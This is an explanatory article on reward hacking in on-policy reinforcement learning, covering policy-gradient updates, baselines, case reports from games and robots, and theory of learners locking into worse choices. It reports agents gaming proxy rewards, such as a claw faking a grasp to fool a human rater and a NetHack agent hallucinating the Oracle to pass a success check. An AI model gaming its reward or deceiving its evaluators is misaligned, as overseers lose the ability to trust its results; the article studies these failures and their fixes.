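# Persistence of reward hacking in on-policy reinforcement learning and whether update rules can remove it

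## What reward hacking and on-policy learning are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Reward hacking occurs when the program earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained a program on those points, and its boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.

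The points were a *proxy reward*, the reward on which a learner actually trains. The *true reward* measures what the designer wanted, here something like finishing fast and ahead of the other boats, and the learner usually never sees it. Circling the lagoon is a *shortcut*, the specific behaviour a learner uses to hack its reward. Designers use proxies because they can rarely write down the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names two sources of proxies: objectives that people write by hand, and reward functions that a program infers from human feedback, which can be noisy or inconsistent. Games and robotics mostly use the first kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter. The robot could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables, and its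 *reward trace*, the record of proxy reward during training, would look fine.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that compares policies. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. For example, a robot might clean a house with three rooms, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward but only the attic adds 1 to the proxy. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic then raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between the robot's eight possible cleaning plans raises the proxy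 reward while lowering the true reward.

This standard is strict. If the learner can randomise freely among its actions, a pair of rewards meets it only if one of the two is constant. Skalse and colleagues also assume nothing about the path that training takes through the space of policies, so we can infer from hackability that a bad path exists, but not whether a given algorithm will follow it or ever return from it. Other definitions set a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The choice of definition matters mostly to experimenters, who need a rule for counting hacks.

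### The on-policy loop

A learner is *on-policy* if it learns only from actions that its current policy produced, or a policy a few updates old. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, sets out the basic version, which repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. An episode is one complete attempt, such as one race.
2. For every action in the batch, add up the rewards that came after it. The sum is the *return*.
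3. Subtract a *baseline*, usually the average return to expect from that situation. What remains is the *advantage*.
4. Refit the baseline to the returns that just came in.
5. Make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, then go back to step 1 with the changed policy.

In symbols, the policy-gradient update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[G_i - b(s_i)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

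Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $N$ is the number of sampled actions. $G_i$ is the return that followed action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $b(s_i)$ is the baseline. The gradient at the end is the direction to move $\theta$ to make $a_i$ more likely. The update makes each action the policy just took more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, and less likely if it turned out worse.

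OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of an online course, explains that the sum in the formula estimates the true gradient only when the most recent policy generated the batch, so every step requires a new batch. It matters more for shortcuts that the sum has one term per sampled action, so an action the policy never takes contributes no term of its own, however much reward it would have earned.

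A toy race illustrates the loop. In each episode, the learner makes one choice: finish the course, circle the lagoon, or drift. The reward is 1 for finishing, 0.7 for circling and 0 for drifting. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses these rewards for an abstract three-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same three options. Suppose the policy initially finishes in 10% of episodes, circles in 60% and drifts in 30%. Its expected reward is 0.52. With 0.52 as the baseline, finishing has an advantage of 0.48 and circling has an advantage of 0.18, so whenever the learner tries either one, the update makes that choice more likely.

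But circling turns up six times as often as finishing. In a softmax policy, a common form, each action has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Weighting each advantage by the action's frequency gives the average push on its score, which is 0.108 for circling and 0.048 for finishing. The worse action's score therefore rises more than twice as fast. This corrects itself later if the policy still finishes now and then, because circling has a negative advantage once the expected reward climbs above 0.7. However, the policy may stop sampling finishing before then.

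### Changing the update rule, the objective or the data

An *update rule* determines how sampled rewards change the policy, and it leaves the reward function unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the formula above into a step size, a baseline and the gradient term. People change the update rule by varying the step size, the baseline or the optimiser.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, but in any actual batch the baseline determines the sign of the advantage. Every circling episode makes circling more likely if the baseline is 0.5 and less likely if it is 0.8. Chung and colleagues call an update rule's tendency to reinforce whatever it just sampled *committal behaviour*, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a formal rate for it.

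The *natural policy gradient* rescales the update by the geometry of the policy. For a softmax policy, it divides the change in a sampled action's score by the probability of that action. Suppose finishing has fallen to 0.1% of episodes and is then sampled once, with an advantage of 0.3. The plain gradient raises its score by about $0.3\alpha$ and the natural gradient by about $300\alpha$. The larger update can correct bad behavior quickly, but it can also establish it quickly, because the rule gives a rare bad action the same boost whenever the baseline is low enough to make its advantage positive.

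*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how far each update moves the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes it as the most widely used on-policy algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the learner makes several passes over each batch, but the objective is clipped so that moving an action's probability outside roughly 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

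The clip is relative, which has a cost for rare actions. If finishing stands at 0.1%, the incentive to raise it runs out at 0.12%. At that pace it needs about 34 updates to reach half of all episodes, and each of those updates needs at least one finishing episode in its batch. (The clip removes an incentive and is not a hard wall, so a real policy can overshoot.)

Changes to the *objective* alter which policy is best. An *entropy bonus*, which is extra reward for keeping the policy random, is one such change, though people often class it as exploration because a more random policy tries more things. In the toy race, the policy that maximises reward plus 0.1 times its entropy finishes in about 95% of episodes and still circles in about 5%. Chung and colleagues note that the bonus keeps the policy from collapsing onto one bad action, but also keeps it from converging fully on the best one.

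A *KL penalty* discourages a policy from moving away from a reference policy. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The term covers two kinds of penalty. Schulman and colleagues tested a penalty on the distance from the policy before the current update. That reference moves along with the learner, so the penalty only slows the policy's movement, as a smaller step size would. A penalty on the distance from a fixed reference policy changes the objective, because it permanently lowers the score of some high-reward policies. Adding a reward term, such as a penalty for circling, also changes the objective.

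The third thing to change is the data. Exploration schemes make the learner try actions that its policy would seldom choose, for instance by picking at random in a small share of cases. In *off-policy learning*, the learner trains on actions that a different policy chose. These often come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which is why Anzalone judges that off-policy methods need fewer samples. Chung and colleagues instead propose off-policy sampling to prevent the learner from choosing the same inferior action forever. They sample from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely, then reweight the results to correct for the difference between the two policies.

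### Three situations that call for different answers

The toy race can go wrong in three ways, and "can an update rule remove the shortcut?" is a different question in each.

| Situation | Finishing pays | Circling pays | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior shortcut | 1 | 0.7 | mixed, circling common |
| Reward-preferred shortcut | 1 | 1.2 | any |
| Shortcut left over after a repair | 1 | 0.7, formerly 1.2 | circles in 99.9% of episodes |

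An *inferior shortcut* earns less proxy reward than the intended behaviour, so a learner that settles on it is doing badly even by the standard it trains on. Removing the shortcut is then an ordinary optimisation problem, and any update rule that reliably reaches the best policy under the proxy will solve it. Getting stuck on such a shortcut is a realistic possibility. Skalse and colleagues point out that some well-known examples of hacking are not optimal under their proxies, and that reinforcement learning often converges to suboptimal policies.

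A *reward-preferred shortcut* earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour, so the advantages change sign. A policy that splits its episodes evenly between finishing and circling has an expected reward of 1.1. Finishing then has an advantage of −0.1, and a correct update makes it rarer. An update rule that ended up with a policy that finishes the race would have to be bad at raising reward. CoastRunners itself belongs in this category. OpenAI reports that circling scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus meant to help the agent learn, that changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

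Some changes to the objective can still help. The earlier entropy bonus, at the same weight of 0.1, leaves circling at about 88%, so the policy still circles more often than it finishes. The effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference policy and the penalty's weight. If the fixed reference finishes in 99% of episodes and circles in 1%, a weight of 0.1 holds circling to about 7%, while a weight of 0.02 lets it rise above 99%. The designer also needs a reference policy that already behaves well, and getting one means solving much of the problem by other means.

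In the last situation, the designer has noticed the circling and cut the reward for it to 0.7, but the policy still circles. Under the repaired reward, circling is an inferior shortcut, so an update rule could in principle remove it. But the policy starts with only a 0.001 probability of finishing. The average push on the score of finishing is that probability times an advantage of 0.3, about 250 times weaker than for a policy that splits evenly between finishing and circling. The learner also updates on sampled batches rather than on this average, and with 100 episodes per batch, about nine batches in ten contain no finishing episode. Chung and colleagues make the general point that a nearly deterministic policy, good or bad, is unlikely to receive the samples that would move it away from its current behavior.

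The baseline is still 1.2 just after the repair, so the first circling episodes have an advantage of −0.5, and the update strongly reduces the probability of circling. As step 4 of the loop refits the baseline to 0.7, the advantage approaches zero and each update reduces that probability less. How much circling is left by then depends on two properties of the update rule, the step size and how quickly the baseline adapts.

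Changing the data addresses the problem more directly. If the learner picks one of the three actions at random in 5% of episodes, it finishes about once in 57 episodes instead of once in 1,000. A replay buffer may still hold finishing episodes from early in training, but it also holds many circling episodes with the old reward of 1.2, which someone has to relabel or delete. Random exploration also works better in the toy race than it would in a real one, because the toy race treats finishing as a single choice. Finishing a real race takes a long run of correct steering decisions, which an occasional random action will almost never produce.

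## Case reports from games and robots

Much of the evidence on reward hacking consists of case reports, in which researchers describe odd behaviour in a learner they trained. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, and most of the cases below appear there. The accounts nearly always describe the shortcut, but they often leave out how anyone noticed it, whether a fix worked, or which algorithm was used. Only two clearly identify the algorithm. The hide-and-seek agents were trained with PPO, an on-policy method, and the brick-stacking arm with an off-policy method.

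### CoastRunners and the claw

OpenAI had included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect success at finishing the race. Instead, the program circled a lagoon for points. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

Circling counts as reward-preferred because it scores higher than any normal finish. The 20 percent lead over the average human isn't enough to show this, since an expert racer might lead by more. The classification also depends on the track, so a reward that is hackable on one course could be harmless on another. Dharna and colleagues think the program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon.

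OpenAI did not name the algorithm or report a fix. It proposed three remedies: imitating human players, having people rate episodes, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Each replaces or supplements the reward without changing the update rule.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the CoastRunners post, also worked on a project that tried the second remedy on a robotics task. Dharna and colleagues recount that the robot had to grasp an object with a claw. A person repeatedly compared two video clips and picked the one that looked closer to success, and the learner trained on a reward inferred from those choices. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the person could see. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge and reported that this solved the particular problem. Dharna and colleagues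 don't name the algorithm or explain how the team first noticed the trick.

The claw does not fit neatly into any of the three situations. If the observer cannot distinguish a fake grasp from a real one, both earn the same reward, and the fake is much easier to learn. A correct update then does not favor the real grasp, so a tie is about as hard for an update rule to fix as a shortcut that earns more reward. The depth cues broke the tie by lowering the reward for the fake grasp.

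### StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learner controls each unit in one army, and the game's scripted AI controls the other army. The designers care about the share of battles won. By default, though, the learners receive reward for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning.

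Some enemy units are Protoss, a race whose shields regenerate if they take no damage for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the learners exploited this by passing up chances to kill Protoss units, letting the shields recover and then shooting them down again.

Suppose a unit has $H$ points of health and $S$ points of shield. Killing it directly earns credit for $H + S$ points of damage. A team that strips the shield $n$ times before killing it earns credit for $H + nS$, and can still collect the bonuses for killing and winning if it finishes within the time limit. Stripping the shield repeatedly therefore earns more unless the team loses too many units in the extra fighting. Samvelyan described the behaviour as maximising the reward, which makes it a reward-preferred shortcut, but he gave no scores to confirm this and did not explain how the team spotted it. Dharna and colleagues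 mention that the designers patched the behaviour but don't describe the patch.

The second exploit came from runs without the shaped reward, in which the learners presumably earned reward only for winning or losing. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalled that the reward was rising and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area the learners controlled. The game then handed the units back to its built-in AI, which fought reasonably well. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in, but nobody reports what the learners did after that change.

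Foerster described this behaviour too as maximising the reward, but that is less convincing here because the scripted AI also controls the enemy. In the four benchmark scenarios with identical armies, handing over control should win roughly half the battles, giving an average reward near 0 if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. A team that learned to win more than half its battles would get more reward by fighting for itself. In most of the other scenarios the enemy has a larger army, so the script would presumably do even worse. The handover would then be an inferior shortcut that beat whatever the learners could manage early in training, but this is uncertain without win rates for those first experiments.

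Dharna and colleagues say the handover happened after shield farming was patched, which implies that the learners had found a way around the fix. Foerster's account suggests they had not, since he places the handover in the first experiments without reward shaping, which used a different reward. The benchmark paper discusses both QMIX, which learns the value of actions, and COMA, which learns a policy with a special baseline. Neither man linked the exploits to either algorithm.

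### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used PPO to train a team of hiders against a team of seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. At each timestep, the hiders earn 1 if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. An episode lasts 240 timesteps, and the hiders get a head start for the first 40%, when the seekers cannot move and neither team is rewarded or penalized. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

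The hiders' first shortcut was to run away. Early versions of the arena had no edge, and Dharna and colleagues report that hiders would grab a wall and back away forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then added outer walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. Packt Hub, a trade news site that reproduced OpenAI's list of exploits, describes the behavior as less common, saying that hiders without the penalty learned to run away with a box only "in rare cases". Both accounts could be right if hiders seldom discovered the trick but always won once they had.

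Baker and colleagues also compared runs with and without walls at the same batch size, which is unusual for a case report. With one agent per team and randomly placed walls, training went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. Without walls it stopped after two, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. With teams of one to three agents, training reached four stages even without walls, and the researchers report no running away. So changing the environment alone could determine whether this shortcut appeared, but only in some set-ups.

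In an arena without an edge, hiders who successfully run away earn the maximum reward of 1 at every scored timestep. A perfect fort can at best match that, and once the seekers can break into forts, running away earns more reward. The penalty reversed this by deducting as much reward for a trip outside as hiders earn in ten timesteps of successful hiding.

Box surfing appeared much later, after the hiders had learned to build forts, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker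 that grips the box it is standing on moves the box as well.

Baker and colleagues report no change to the physics. Instead, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort. This only partly worked, since their reward kept falling even after they discovered it. The researchers think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

It is also debatable whether box surfing is a hack. Baker and colleagues present it as a success, the fifth stage of strategy, but they also list it among the exploits of "small inaccuracies" in the environment's design. If it counts as a hack, it is probably reward-preferred, because a seeker facing a closed fort with the ramps locked far away has few other ways to earn reward. That can change during training, though the reward function stays the same, because surfing earns much less reward against hiders who have locked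 every box.

The third shortcut was to remove the ramps from the arena. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it slipped through the wall and seekers could no longer use it. Seekers had a separate exploit, launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The team reports no fix for either. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for bringing objects outside, which would discourage pushing ramps out, but they do not present the penalty as a response to the ramp removal. They also give no figures showing whether removing a ramp earned more than locking it in place, so the classification of this shortcut is unknown.

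Two of the hide-and-seek experiments varied the learning algorithm, although neither was meant to stop an exploit. One varied the batch size. With the default of 64,000, agents reached the fourth stage, in which hiders lock the ramps away, after about 132 million episodes. According to OpenAI's post on the project, agents trained with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached it in the episodes allotted. The other experiment changed the network that predicts future returns and so supplies PPO's baseline. This network normally receives information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, the agents never got beyond the third stage on the same computing budget.

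Surfing came fifth, so these weaker learners presumably never surfed. But they also failed to learn the ramp defence, which the researchers wanted. A change to the baseline or the batch size can prevent a learner from finding a shortcut by making it worse at learning, so a fall in hacking only counts as a fix if the learner still acquires the intended behaviour.

### NetHack and Minecraft

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and return to the surface, which is called Ascension. Ascension is so rare that a learner rewarded only for it would have no reward to learn from, so designers commonly train on the game score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that in a NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early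 levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. They do not name the algorithms, explain how the organisers noticed this, or report a fix.

Camping evidently earned more than the alternatives these agents had tried, such as going deeper and dying. The account gives no scores to show whether it also earns more than Ascension. If Ascension earns more, camping is an inferior shortcut, but an on-policy learner still cannot reinforce an Ascension it never samples.

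A later NetHack case complicates the idea that better exploration removes shortcuts. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to find the Oracle, a character located somewhere on levels 4 to 9. Klissarov's team added a reward model built from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on a task where earlier methods often failed.

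The researchers then examined the agent's trajectories. It stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold made the agent hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at each timestep, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check counted this as finding the real Oracle. No earlier algorithm had found this hack, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more deeply. As with the fake grasp, the hallucinated Oracle earned the same reward as the real one and was easier to reach. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix.

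The clearest example in the collection of a shortcut that yields less reward than the intended behavior comes from Minecraft. Researchers at OpenAI first trained a model to imitate human players from online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it tasks that need a long chain of tools, such as getting a diamond. The agent was rewarded for obtaining items along the way. It learned to click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid filled up. The item then appeared in the inventory and triggered the reward, but the agent had not really crafted it and could not use it. Without a usable crafting table, the agent could not make the wooden pickaxe it needed to reach the later, larger rewards.

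The researchers fixed the problem without changing the reward. They started from a different model, trained on only the first few minutes of human games, and the agent did not end up exploiting the glitch. They think this is because people craft basic tools properly in those minutes, so the second model started with a stronger tendency to do the same. Once an agent often reaches the advanced tools, phantom crafting brings a quick reward but a much lower total, so they expect the agent to abandon the trick if it comes across it again. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the comparison supports the general point that a learner's starting behaviour can determine whether it falls into a trap. The account omits which reinforcement-learning algorithm the researchers used and how they discovered the glitch.

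### The brick-stacking arm

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward for stacking alone, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick. They then added partial rewards for intermediate steps. In the final version, the arm receives 0.125 at each timestep when its fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. A smoothly varying term raises the 0.25 to as much as 0.5 as the held brick approaches the stacking site.

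While the researchers were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it, because a grasping reward was calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. The researchers do not identify the point, but if it was on the underside, for example, turning the brick over would raise that point without any grasp. They also do not explain how they noticed the problem or how they corrected it, though moving the reference point is the obvious fix. Their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

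If the final reward values already applied when the flip appeared, flipping scored lower than stacking. Without stacking, an arm could receive at most 0.5 per timestep, or 75 over a 150-timestep episode. Popov and colleagues report that policies averaging over 100 stack reliably. However, the researchers were still changing the reward at the time, so the values may have been different.

A second failure in the same project is more informative about traps. In some versions the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward, even though stacking earns more over a whole episode. The learner was an extended version of DDPG, an off-policy method that trains on a replay buffer, so off-policy learning from stored experience does not by itself prevent a learner from getting stuck on an inferior shortcut.

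Popov and colleagues got past the grasping stage in two ways. One was the smoothly varying reward, which gives credit for progress between grasping and stacking. The other was to start the arm at random points along the path that an already trained controller took to a finished stack, so that some episodes began with the task almost done. With these starts, the arm needed only the plain stacking reward, and every training run produced a robust policy within a million timesteps. A learner with the same reward and the usual starts made no progress. The new starts are a change to the data, but they require a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do much of the task.

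### Robots since 2025

The robot cases in Dharna and colleagues' chapters on reward hacking are all from 2024 or earlier, including a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. Published case reports from 2025 and 2026 on physical robots or in GPU simulators, which run thousands of simulated robots at once, are much harder to find. (A 2026 project that trains a humanoid in stages comes up below, under reward traces.)

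The scarcity of case reports from robots probably has more to do with what people publish than with how often robots hack their rewards. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a paper on an open-source GPU framework, describes the usual cycle of writing a reward function, training a policy in simulation and deploying it on the robot. The framework makes it quick to adjust parameters and try again. The paper also notes that GPU simulation especially suits on-policy methods, so there should be plenty of on-policy robot training in which hacks could appear. But an engineer who sees a strange gait can edit a reward term and rerun the training, and has little reason to write a case report about it.

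### What the fixes changed

The table lists what people changed in response to each shortcut, or what change got round it.

| Case | Learner | Change | What it altered | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Unclear | None reported | – | Reward-preferred |
| StarCraft II, shields | Unclear | A patch, no details | Reward or environment | Reward-preferred, on Samvelyan's account |
| StarCraft II, handover | Unclear | New boundary logic | Environment | Unknown, perhaps inferior |
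| Hide-and-seek, running away | PPO | Outer walls and a penalty | Environment and reward | Tie or reward-preferred before the fix |
| Hide-and-seek, box surfing | PPO | None by the researchers; hiders learned to lock boxes | Opponents' behaviour | Reward-preferred until hiders adapted |
| Hide-and-seek, ramps pushed out | PPO | None reported | – | Unknown |
| NetHack, camping | Unclear | None reported | – | Unknown |
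| NetHack, hallucinated Oracle | Unclear | None reported | – | Tie |
| Claw | Unclear | Visual depth cues | Observer | Tie before the fix |
| Minecraft, phantom crafting | Unclear | Different pretrained model | Starting policy | Inferior |
| Arm, flipped brick | DDPG (off-policy) | Not spelled out | Probably reward | Probably inferior |
| Arm, never stacking | DDPG (off-policy) | Smoother reward; new starting points | Reward; data | Inferior |

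Nobody in these reports fixed a shortcut by changing the step size, the baseline or the optimiser. The closest changes were to the learner's starting policy or starting points, and both helped with inferior shortcuts. Whether a fix counts as a change to the reward or to the environment depends partly on convenience. Dharna and colleagues point out that the StarCraft II designers could have penalised the handover instead of blocking it, and say they would then have classified the case under flawed rewards.

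The table does not show that update rules cannot remove shortcuts, because hardly anyone reports trying. A researcher who sees a boat circling in a lagoon can usually identify the faulty reward within minutes, and repairing it takes less work than experimenting with optimisers. Researchers who did try other optimisers first and failed would rarely mention it in an anecdote.

Selection also tends to bias the collection in the other direction, toward overstating how persistent shortcuts are. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising. If a learner picks up a shortcut early and drops it after a few hundred more updates, or if a smaller step size makes it disappear, this looks like ordinary tuning and nobody writes it up. We also can't use the collection to estimate how often shortcuts occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Most of the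 cases also lack a comparison run. The main exceptions are the runs without walls in hide-and-seek, the two starting models in Minecraft, and the different rewards and starting points for the brick-stacking arm.

The reports are least informative about whether a learner can abandon a shortcut after the reward is repaired. Testing this requires repairing the reward and continuing to train the same policy. The accounts of the claw, the StarCraft II battles and the runaway hiders do not make clear whether the researchers did this or started again from scratch. The account of a Pokémon agent that stood watching animated flowers because they counted as novel is also unclear. The agent's designer raised the threshold for novelty, and "the agent began to explore the rest of the map", which could describe either the old policy recovering or a new one that never learned to watch the flowers.

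## Theory of how a learner's own samples lock in a worse choice

Case reports seldom show whether a failure came from a faulty reward or from a learner that got stuck, but mathematical analysis can distinguish the two in a small enough problem. Chung and colleagues analyse a learner with only two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0. They prove that the learner, when trained with the natural policy gradient, can keep choosing the 0-reward action, an inferior shortcut, forever.

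### The trap with two actions

The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and picks the better of two actions with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely, and when $\theta$ is very negative the policy almost always picks the worse one.

The plain gradient multiplies the advantage by $1-p$ if the learner drew the better action and by $-p$ if it drew the worse one. The natural gradient then divides by $p(1-p)$, which measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in $\theta$. With step size $\alpha$ and a fixed baseline $b$, the two possible updates are

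$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1-b}{p_t}\ \text{ (better action)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{b}{1-p_t}\ \text{ (worse action)}$$

If the baseline $b$ is below zero, even a reward of 0 counts as better than expected, so each draw of the worse action lowers $\theta$ and makes that action more likely next time. Each such draw lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha|b|$, so after $t$ of them in a row from a starting value $\theta_0$, the probability of the better action is at most $e^{\theta_0 - \alpha|b|t}$.

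The chance of never drawing the better action is the infinite product $(1-p_0)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots$. Products like this often shrink to zero, but they stay above zero if the probabilities $p_t$ add up to a finite number. Here they do, because they shrink exponentially. Chung and colleagues' Proposition 1 puts a number on it for any start with $\theta_0 \le 0$:

$$P(\text{worse action forever}) \ \ge\ (1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

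Take a start of −1, a step size of 1 and a baseline of −1. The bound is $(1-e^{-1})(1-e^{-2}) \approx 0.55$. Multiplying out the actual probabilities gives a somewhat higher figure:

| Worse draws so far | $\theta$ | Chance that the next draw is the better action | Chance that every draw, including the next, is the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 26.9% | 0.731 |
| 1 | −2.37 | 8.6% | 0.668 |
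| 2 | −3.46 | 3.0% | 0.648 |
| 3 | −4.49 | 1.1% | 0.641 |
| 4 | −5.50 | 0.4% | 0.638 |

The last column levels off at 0.637, so this learner has a 64% chance of never trying the right action, even though it starts with a better than one-in-four chance of picking it.

The printed bound is wrong because its proof compares a sum that starts at $t=1$ with an integral that also starts at 1 instead of 0. For a starting value of −5, the formula gives 0.991, but the true probability is 0.989. The corrected bound, $(1-e^{\theta_0})^{1-1/(\alpha b)}$, is weaker (0.40 in the example) but still positive, so the conclusion holds.

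In simulations with the baseline at −1, Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. As the step size grew, the share that ended up on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. A smaller step size makes the trap less likely but does not eliminate it. In the worked example, cutting the step size to 0.1 lowers the corrected bound to about 0.6%, and no positive step size brings it to zero.

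The trap requires only that the baseline be below the worse action's reward, so it doesn't depend on the value −1, which looks contrived when the rewards are 0 and 1. In a task where every reward is positive, a freshly initialised baseline network that outputs roughly zero creates the same condition until its output rises above the worse action's reward. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the trap in this problem, because the worse action then has a negative advantage and the updates from both actions raise $\theta$.

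### Equal variance, opposite outcomes

Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce variance, the random scatter of the updates around their average. Chung and colleagues tested whether variance explains the trap by comparing baselines with the same variance, which should be equally safe if it does. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline, which is $1-p$ in the two-action problem, up or down by the same amount. Shifts of +1.5 and −1.5, for example, produce identical variance. They proved that any downward shift of more than 1 leaves a positive chance of permanent failure, while any shift smaller than 1 in either direction leads to the better action. For upward shifts of 1 or more, they proved only that $\theta$ eventually passes any given level, which doesn't guarantee that it stays there.

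Their three-action problem, which supplied the toy race's rewards, shows the same asymmetry. In that race's terms, the policy initially finished in 0.6% of episodes, circled in 12% and drifted in 88%. With the baseline shifted down by 0.5, the natural gradient quickly produced nearly deterministic policies, some of which circled. With the baseline shifted up by 0.5, all runs learned to finish.

The lowest-variance baseline also failed in some runs. Chung and colleagues prove that it can fail permanently even if the policy starts out choosing all three actions equally often. The baseline then starts at the average reward, about 0.57, so circling, with a reward of 0.7, has an advantage of about 0.13. If the learner happens to draw circling several times, circling becomes more likely. The baseline's formula gives less weight to an action's reward as that action becomes dominant, so the baseline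 falls toward 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. The advantage of circling grows toward 0.2, and the learner chooses it even more often.

The *value baseline*, which is the policy's own expected reward, also starts at 0.57 but rises toward 0.7 as circling takes over, so the advantage of circling shrinks. All of Chung and colleagues' natural-gradient runs with this baseline in the three-action problem reached the best action, although those from the unfavourable start were so slow that the researchers trained them for twice as long.

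The safest baseline is between the best and second-best rewards, here between 0.7 and 1. Finishing is then the only action with a positive advantage, so sampling any action makes finishing more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then reaches the best action with probability 1, despite higher variance. But a designer has to know roughly what the best action's reward is to choose such a baseline, and a learner stuck on a shortcut has no data on that reward.

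### Longer tasks

These proofs cover a single repeated choice. To see whether the pattern extends to sequences of choices, Chung and colleagues trained learners in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The learner starts in one corner room, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the two neighbouring rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. The far goal is still the best after discounting for the longer walk (about 0.87, against 0.54 and 0.27), so the nearer goals are inferior shortcuts.

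With the natural gradient, lower baselines made the policy lose its randomness faster and collect less reward. With the lowest baseline, shifted down by 1, the final policy reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to more reward but kept the policy too random to settle fully on the best route. The researchers gave the learners an unusual advantage by computing the exact long-run value of every action instead of estimating it from samples.

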